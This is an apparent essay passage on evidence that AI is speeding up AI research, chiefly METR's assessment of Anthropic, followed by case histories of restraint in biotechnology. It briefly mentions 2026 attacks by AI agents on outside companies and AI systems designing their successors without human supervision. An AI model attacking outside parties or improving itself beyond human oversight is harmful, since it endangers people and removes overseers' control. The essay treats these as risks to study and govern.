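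Most of the staff on the project nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this claim to well-specified tasks, disagreed among themselves, and said they would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR found a large acceleration surprising, for reasons similar to Thorstad's. If returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, some other input has to grow a lot before overall progress can speed up.

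That input was probably AI. Training compute had been growing all along, but the investigators were confident that its growth had not sped up, so it helps explain the steady progress but not the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore have made its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

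Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. The investigators saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Recursive self-improvement had therefore begun in Ord's broad sense, but each cycle still depended on people.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that a shortage of data, training compute, compute for experiments or better algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This would be an important answer to the sceptics if it held up. But METR was not confident in the finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived.

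METR said the true acceleration might be higher than its estimate, because some growth rates had recently increased further and the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. It might also be lower, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, which can exaggerate how useful a model is. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

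### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

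Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that revealing what was driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His reason makes sense if the speed-up is dangerous, but it also means that the most important evidence on the question may stay secret for as long as it matters.

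The difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR shows why outside access is useful. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

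The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, but it matters more for deciding whether a company has reached a threshold it set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its policy.

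METR takes no payment for such assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like fast progress but worry about progress it could not control.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. The analysis would be most useful if it included the unreleased models' index scores, because other researchers could then repeat the calculation behind the 1.9 figure.

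### Why twice as fast is not yet an explosion

METR compared the slope of a line before and after October 2025. An intelligence explosion would also require the pace to keep rising because the models keep improving. A single jump to a faster pace could come from one good idea. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method, so the acceleration could have happened without any feedback loop.

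Epoch compares its index with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete, so steady growth in the index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in task length. If that length had been doubling every seven months and progress became twice as fast, it would double every three and a half months. That would be a very large change, but growth would still be exponential.

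The next table shows that we can infer little about future progress from the present pace. Each row starts at twice the old pace and then follows a different invented rule. The figures give total progress, measured in years at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra speed halves every year | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| It stays at twice the old pace | 2 | 4 | 6 |
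| It doubles every year | 2.9 | 8.7 | 20 |
| It doubles with every 2 old years of progress | 3.4 | infinite | infinite |

The last row reaches infinity after about 17 months, but only because it leaves out the generation time that Ord emphasises. After one year, the four totals lie between 1.7 and 3.4, a range not much wider than METR's uncertainty about today's pace. With noisy data, someone might need most of a second year to tell a fading speed-up from the start of an explosion.

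AI can also speed up research a good deal without producing a loop that sustains itself. Suppose people and compute would improve the models by 10% in each round, and that AI adds to this an amount equal to a fixed share $g$ of the previous round's improvement. If $g$ is 0.4, the improvement per round climbs from 10% to 14% to 15.6%, and settles at about 16.7%. In general, AI multiplies the pace by

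$$\frac{1}{1-g}$$

The loop becomes self-sustaining only if $g$ reaches 1. Below 1, AI still speeds up progress as long as people and compute keep contributing, but the pace levels off. METR's finding that AI had greatly increased the pace is therefore compatible with Wu's estimate that the loops were strengthening but not yet self-sustaining.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In September 2026, two months before METR published its assessment, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion was not under way. Models could work alone for only a short time on OpenAI's research tasks. Epoch's public capability index was rising at a steady rate rather than accelerating. He also estimated that the feedback loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

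His first observation is consistent with METR's findings. A model that can't finish a research project alone can still write the code for an experiment, find the error when it fails and summarise the results while a person decides what to do next. But the observation is a good argument against the claim that AI research will soon run without people. Someone who has to check the work every hour or two cannot supervise many projects at once.

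The steady public index is harder to reconcile with a doubled pace, although it leaves out unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a different account, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Peter Wildeford, whom he quotes, also stresses that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included.

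The two indices may also measure somewhat different skills. Before METR's report came out, Todd guessed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other tasks that take a model many steps, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's. He thought the coding tasks mattered more for starting a feedback loop. If he is right, an acceleration in AI research could appear in Anthropic's index first. But he had not been able to get a clear explanation of the difference, and a company's own index is less independent than a public one.

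Naam's third claim conflicts more directly with METR's. In the simple model above, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a $g$ of 0.1 to 0.2, so AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.25. The next table works backwards from METR's estimates, assuming in each case that AI caused 80% of the increase.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI | Value of g |
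|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times | 0.53 |

Naam's estimate fits the bottom of METR's range but not the middle. At METR's central figure, the loop would have to become about 2.5 times as strong to sustain itself. This comparison is rough, since Naam may measure the loop's strength differently and the 80% is a guess. Still, it shows that the two sides disagree by much less than the words "explosion" and "no explosion" imply. Even at three times the old pace, $g$ is only a little over half of what a runaway requires.

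But $g$ may not stay the same. As AI takes over more of the research, a better model can improve more parts of the next one.

Another reason for caution is that METR studied only one company. Anthropic may have found better methods than its rivals, or may have been catching up after a slow start. The lower figure of 1.4 for models from all developers is consistent with either explanation.

### What people report about their own productivity

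The largest estimates come from Anthropic's own staff. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that.

METR considered these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. People answered them with little effort, and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company in proportion. If Anthropic's staff did 55% of their work 12 times as fast and the other 45% at the old speed, the company would work about twice as fast. The 12-fold and twofold speedups could therefore both be right, though people may also have misjudged the 12-fold figure.

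In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

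Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that the programmers chose tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take before they knew whether they could use AI. This made it hard for them to skew the result by picking easier tasks for one condition. They also recorded their screens. However, everyone knew during the work whether AI was allowed.

The trial doesn't show whether AI slows programmers down now. The tools it tested are far behind today's, and the programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they needed less help than most people would. Their poor judgment of their own speed is still relevant. Using AI can feel faster because it takes less effort, and nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

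METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 found that the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the measure. On a single question about different dates, respondents put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027 (METR 2026). The first of these dates falls roughly in the period when the trial found a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so their results don't contradict each other, but the mismatch is a reason not to take the respondents' multipliers literally.

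METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group it studied, perhaps because they knew about the trial. If so, the answers depend partly on what respondents know about past errors, not only on productivity. Survey design matters too. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

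Counting the work people produce avoids their misjudgements but raises other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Using this figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concluded that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved. He assumed that the new code was, line for line, as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him, and he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no person besides himself had.

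The gain in research output depends a lot on how much of the work is coding. In one simple model, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by $8^s$, where $s$ is coding's share of the work. A share of one third doubles output, while a share of one fifth multiplies it by only about 1.5. The gain is smaller still if AI writes longer code than people would. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

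Surveys and counts of code are thus consistent with METR's estimate but add little to it. The rise in finished models' scores is better evidence, because a researcher who only feels faster does not produce a better model.

### How forecasters responded

METR's findings surprised even some people who had long expected AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who researches the risks of advanced AI, had forecast a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz had already expected fast progress, so he changed his view only slightly. He noted that the pace was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly leads to superintelligence. He thought a simple extrapolation put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away.

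Benjamin Todd extrapolated a different series, Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend held, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But a share cannot rise above 100%, and the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks implies that those tasks would also limit the overall speed the most.

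Some forecasts made before METR's investigation gave much later dates. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple eight-parameter model in which AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, five years after Todd's date for near-full automation. METR's results are a good reason to move such forecasts earlier, because they suggest that research had sped up more than most people outside the companies thought. They are weaker support for Todd's date, because we can't tell from a year of progress at twice the old pace when AI will be able to do the parts of research that people still lead.

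Garicano and Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which supports part of the sceptics' view. METR's finding of no strong diminishing returns does not refute this, because a growing supply of AI labour can hide the rising difficulty.

### Observations that would help to settle the dispute

Anthropic's unreleased models offer an early test. If the company releases them, or models at least as capable, Epoch can score them alongside other companies' models. If Epoch's public index then started rising faster, Naam would lose one of his main pieces of evidence. If it kept rising at its old rate, the acceleration would look more like a feature of Anthropic's benchmarks. Faster progress at several companies would be more convincing than faster progress at one, because it would be harder to explain as catching up.

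An explosion also requires the pace to rise again. Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If AI help drives progress and their reports are even roughly right, the index should have risen noticeably faster in late 2026 than it did earlier in the year. If it instead rose at the same rate, that would suggest that something else had become the bottleneck, such as compute for experiments or the time people take to decide what to try.

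The kind of work that AI does matters as much as the amount. McCandlish wrote that, according to METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Believers would have a much stronger case if an AI system found a major improvement to training, tested it and used it in the next model with little human help, especially if this happened repeatedly and took less time each round. If AI instead wrote nearly all the code for years while people still supplied the important ideas, that would strengthen the sceptics' case.

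Public discoveries could provide evidence that no company can redact. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined whether language models had increased the rate at which people announced new results in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. A lasting rise in new algorithms would be especially relevant, since a software explosion would depend partly on better algorithms.

A slowdown in the supply of chips would be the best test of whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. Companies kept adding compute throughout the period METR studied, so nobody knows how fast AI could improve without that growth. If compute stopped growing and models still improved at twice the old pace, AI researchers would be making up for the missing chips, as a software explosion requires. If progress slowed too, the sceptics would be right that faster research still depends on more hardware.

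## What restraint of genetic engineering and cloning achieved

Vinge thought that a country that gave up a useful technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. Since the early 1970s, biologists and governments have tried to hold back several technologies, with mixed results. Researchers once stopped a promising line of work for months although no law required it, but the Soviet Union broke a treaty for about 20 years.

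### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another, and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put off the experiment.

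In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired for the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The committee could not enforce its request, but The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the moratorium as widely accepted.

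The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with rules. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle of matching each experiment's containment to its estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The scientists also agreed to keep postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

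The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main agency for funding medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For one class of experiments, researchers had to use bacteria that each had at most a one in 100 million chance of preserving the new DNA outside the laboratory.

The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, though most companies followed them too. The NIH began to relax them in 1978, because tests had shown that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and years of work had led to no known accident. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982, so the delay had not stopped the field from progressing.

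This is a good precedent for a short pause with a clear purpose. It is weaker evidence about whether people can give up something valuable permanently, because nobody at Asilomar wanted to. It is also hard to say how much danger the rules averted. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 request, later thought the alarm was baseless. If he was right, the rules prevented very little harm, but nobody could have known that in 1974 without doing the experiments.

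*Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the meeting's guidelines served as the model for the NIH's but that the meeting's broader implications remain controversial. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so that they could settle laboratory safety in a few days. They also invited few people from outside science, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Some members of the public got a say in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, which suggests that the scientists had less to fear from the public than many of them thought.

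### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The decision to leave out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly starting to apply the new genetics to germ warfare.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, and at about the same time set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker. The whole programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons, and tried to engineer strains that antibiotics could not kill. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior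 scientists defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The convention had no inspectors, and inspection rules would have been hard to write because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Soviet officials also suspected that the United States was cheating, although it had destroyed its stockpile. Because they trusted neither the United States nor the treaty, they had a strong reason to continue their own weapons program in secret.

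Most countries seem to have complied with the convention, and the Soviet Union had to hide its work, which made that work slower and more expensive. But a single large violator was enough to create most of the danger the convention was supposed to remove.

### Reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They had removed the nucleus from one sheep's egg and replaced it with the nucleus of a cell from another sheep's udder. Only one of the 277 eggs they made this way produced a lamb.

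Kass and others called for bans on moral grounds, and governments acted quickly. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It has been in force since 2001, but only for the countries that ratified it. Britain never joined, but passed its own law against reproductive cloning in 2001.

That same year France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty to ban reproductive cloning. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but the negotiations broke down over therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone an embryo to obtain cells for research or treatment, without starting a pregnancy. The American government and many Catholic countries wanted to ban both. Britain, China and others would accept a treaty only if it let each country decide whether to allow therapeutic cloning.

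In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration against all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". According to the United Nations' record of the vote, 84 countries (fewer than half of the members) voted for it, 34 voted against, 37 abstained and 36 were absent. Singapore's delegate complained that the original plan, on which everyone agreed, had been hijacked. Norway bans both reproductive and therapeutic cloning but voted against the text because it lacked consensus. The declaration is not binding, and countries that allowed therapeutic cloning said it would make no difference to their research, according to BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

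The United States has no federal ban either. The House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did, because its members disagreed about therapeutic cloning too. Several states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims that any attempt to clone a human needs its permission.

Despite these gaps, there is no verified case of a cloned person. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never allowed independent scientists to test her DNA. The absence of human clones is one of the best-known examples of successful restraint, though it is unclear whether the law is responsible.

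Cloning is still dangerous. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. When they used cells from adult monkeys, 42 surrogates produced two babies, and both soon died. A doctor who got similar results with women would cause many miscarriages and perhaps several infant deaths for every healthy child. Few doctors would attempt this even if it were legal.

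Demand for human cloning is also low. Most people who want a genetically related child can have one through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and the others can use donated eggs or sperm. Cloning mainly adds an option for people who want a copy of themselves or of someone who has died. Breeders and pet owners, by contrast, do want copies of animals, and they tolerate failures that would be unacceptable in people. Companies have sold cloned dogs, cats and horses for years.

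Poor safety and weak demand therefore probably explain the absence of human cloning better than the law does, at least in countries without a ban. But these causes are hard to separate from the law, since one reason nobody knows how to clone people safely is that nobody is allowed to practise. If doctors had been free to try since 1997, they might have become much better at it, as they did with IVF, and some demand might have followed. The law may have had its greatest effect by preventing doctors from learning.

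### Edited babies

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting person's descendants can inherit the change. Demand for it is stronger because many couples carry a disease they don't want to pass on. It is also where restraint has most clearly failed, on one occasion.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. His aim was to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to an unknown risk for very little benefit. A third edited child was born the next year. Chinese guidelines already forbade the work. Several American scientists had known or suspected what He was planning, but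 none stopped it.

In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on using edited embryos to make babies. They proposed that countries ban it for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country would decide, following public notice and debate, whether to allow particular uses. No treaty followed. But when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, his government called this premature, and he did not go ahead.

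In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied organisations, one of which represents the gene therapy industry, called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence that editing is safe, the small number of patients who need it while other treatments are improving, and the lack of agreement on the ethics. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out. The three organisations repeated it that November in response to companies that wanted to proceed, and Smith and Hunt (2026) made the same case the following August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

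The companies argue that editing an embryo is cheaper than editing a patient's cells after birth, which often costs millions of dollars because the tool has to reach the right organ. An embryo is a few cells in a dish, and Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites an estimate of a few thousand dollars per embryo by Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the start-up Preventive. Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Cathy Tie now runs Origin Genomics in New York. Her earlier company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders.

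Tie says she wants only to prevent disease. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) quotes the gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov, who doubts that the companies are being honest and thinks their real business is improving babies. Some of their supporters are open about wanting this. Undark describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025 where participants discussed engineering smarter and stronger children, as well as healthier ones. The venue is a hub for the rationalist community, which is known for its concern about the risks of AI, so people who want restraint in one technology may be eager to speed up another.

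Most families at risk can use screening instead, in which a clinic tests several IVF embryos and implants a healthy one. But this doesn't always work. NPR describes a woman with an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer. Each of her embryos has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it, so if a round of IVF yields only three, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them have it. After several rounds she and her husband got one healthy embryo, but she miscarried. They have since invested in Origin and donated three affected embryos to its research.

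For now, the companies and university researchers are experimenting on cells and embryos without starting pregnancies. *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos* (Gefen, 2026) reports that a Columbia team used base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA with less damage, on embryos it never meant to implant. In the United States, a provision that Congress has renewed every year since 2015 stops the FDA from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos. Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to drop the provision. The law professor R. Alta Charo fears clinics will instead open in countries with weaker rules.

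As of late 2026, nobody is known to have produced an edited baby since He Jiankui did in 2018. Eight years is a fairly long time for researchers to leave a well-publicised and inexpensive technique unused. But much of the opposition has rested on safety, and that objection gets weaker as the tools improve. If editing becomes safe, opponents will have to rely on arguments like those of Habermas and Sandel, which persuade far fewer people than the prospect of a sick child does.

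### Mirror life

Scientists who fear mirror life have asked for restraint before anyone has built it. Many molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like a left hand and a right hand. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, but nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, which would consist of reversed molecules throughout.

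In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it. Most antibiotics, and the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria, might not work against it either. It would have less to eat, but if it could survive, it might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds because of their own analysis. They thought it would be at least a decade before anyone could create one.

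Institutions have responded faster to mirror life than they did to germline editing. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high". UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium, and in July the United States barred federal funding for attempts to create mirror organisms. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published the same month, recommends starting work on laws and treaties now because they take so long. No binding global ban exists yet, and funding rules don't cover privately funded work.

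A mirror bacterium would have almost no use, so mirror life should be easy to give up, but *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Mirror molecules make good drugs because the body can't easily break them down, so nobody wants to ban research on them, and scientists disagree about where research should stop on the path from molecules to organisms. It is also uncertain how long creating a mirror organism would take. The Straits Times cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the time needed. If so, preventing mirror life may depend on restraining AI.

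### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has looked for more cases of this kind to learn when people give up large gains from a technology because of harms that would fall on others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which Rick Korzekwa wrote for the group in 2023, draws on three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

One is about geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Heninger estimated that it might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits a thousand times as large, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has blocked even small experiments. Another is about nuclear power, which many countries have banned or made very expensive. In the United States, safety rules have raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. The third is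 about trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until after several vaccines were approved.

Korzekwa concluded that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Drug companies could have infected volunteers without permission, but they would have lost their standing in medicine. Regulators also have a personal reason to be careful, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. This makes restraint more likely to last, though it is unfortunate when the blocked technology is safe, as Korzekwa thinks nuclear power is.

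Scientists have the most influence early on, when their field is small and officials defer to them. That influence can also end a taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

Restraint can also sustain itself. Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 20%, the thousandth unit costs about a ninth as much as the first. A country that stops building reactors doesn't get this practice, so reactors stay expensive and fewer people want them. Human cloning may have stalled for a similar reason.

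Korzekwa admits that some of the study is very speculative, and his biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. For example, society would have gained a lot from faster vaccines, but Pfizer might not have. AI Impacts searched specifically for cases in which restraint seemed to work, so its collection can't show how often restraint fails. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering and biological weapons only as plausible cases that nobody there has investigated.

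### Which conditions carry over to AI

The biological cases differ in several features that might explain why restraint held or failed.

| Case | Gain from going ahead | Who could do it | How outsiders would find out | Substitutes | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Mostly scientific | A fairly small field | Publications | Safer versions of the experiments | None |
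| Reproductive cloning | Small | Few specialists | An announcement or a DNA test | IVF and donors | Deaths among cloned animals |
| Germline editing | Possibly large | Many clinics and laboratories | An announcement or a DNA test | Screening, and treatment after birth | Three children exposed to unknown risks |
| Mirror life | Almost none | Nobody yet | Funding and publications | Mirror molecules without organisms | None |
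| Soviet biological weapons | Military | One large state | Defectors and accidents | Nuclear weapons | Deaths at Sverdlovsk, which officials hid |

AI differs most from these cases in how much there is to gain. Restraint has been strongest where hardly anyone stood to profit, and AI companies expect to earn enormous sums. Korzekwa thought that they would find it easier to capture the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants did. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with Asilomar, arguing that scientific rivals may hold back but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The article is too pessimistic about companies that face a strong regulator, since drug makers routinely wait years for approval. But drug makers all wait under the same rules, and a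 government that sees AI as a military asset may not want to impose any on AI companies.

AI does better on the number of actors. Suppose each actor has a 1% chance of breaking ranks in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ of them hold back for $t$ years is

$$0.99^{\,nt}$$

Over ten years this is about 82% for two actors and 37% for ten, but nearly zero for a hundred. Thousands of laboratories could edit an embryo, so it isn't surprising that one of them did. Only a few companies have enough chips to train a frontier model, though better algorithms may change that.

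The number of actors matters more when even one violation is intolerable. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and the norm against germline editing survived it. Korzekwa points out that most technologies do harm in proportion to how much people build, whereas one powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, the level of restraint achieved with germline editing would not be enough for AI. Mirror life is closer to AI in this respect, since one escaped organism could cause a disaster.

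A large data centre is expensive, uses a great deal of electricity and is harder to hide than a secret biological weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory. But as Korzekwa notes, a data centre training a dangerous model can look like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing. A finished model can also spread as easily as other software. In the 1990s the American government tried to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad, but it had largely given up by 2000 because people could copy the software over the internet. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) similarly concludes that export controls on AI can slow its spread but may not contain it permanently.

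Substitutes helped in almost every case where restraint succeeded. Couples who could not clone themselves had IVF, and chemists who avoid making mirror bacteria can still make mirror drugs. AI has substitutes too, which is one of the more promising facts for those who favour restraint. A specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, could provide some of the medical benefits that people hope to get from superintelligence. But substitutes will not satisfy everyone. The Soviet Union still wanted biological weapons when it had thousands of nuclear warheads, and no narrower product would meet the aims of a company that wants to automate all work.

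Visible harm has often strengthened restraint, but someone has to expose it first. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* describes a recent case in which doctors used gene editing to treat a sick child, rather than to alter an embryo, and the child died. The researchers left the death out of the paper they published in February 2026. Journalists reported it in July, and by November the authorities had fired two researchers and barred them from government projects for five years. The 2026 attacks by AI agents on outside companies might similarly strengthen restraint in AI. A warning can also come too late, or lead people to the wrong conclusion. Korzekwa thinks Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, but much of the public took it as an argument against having any.

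Restraint would also start later in AI than it did in biology. Biologists called for restraint in genetic engineering in 1974, when the field was a few years old, and in mirror life before it existed. AI already has a vast body of published research and many people whose careers depend on it, so a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering would be very hard to establish for the whole field. A taboo might still be possible for a narrower practice that is not yet common, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human supervision. Slowing deployment may not help much with that, because a company could use such systems internally for years without selling them.

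## Could the pursuit of superintelligence be restrained?

By December 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for limits on their industry, and both companies had held back some of their own work. No law or treaty had yet made any company slow down. How far restraint could go beyond this depends on how much time each measure would gain and whether outsiders could tell who was complying.

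### From a pause letter to a draft treaty

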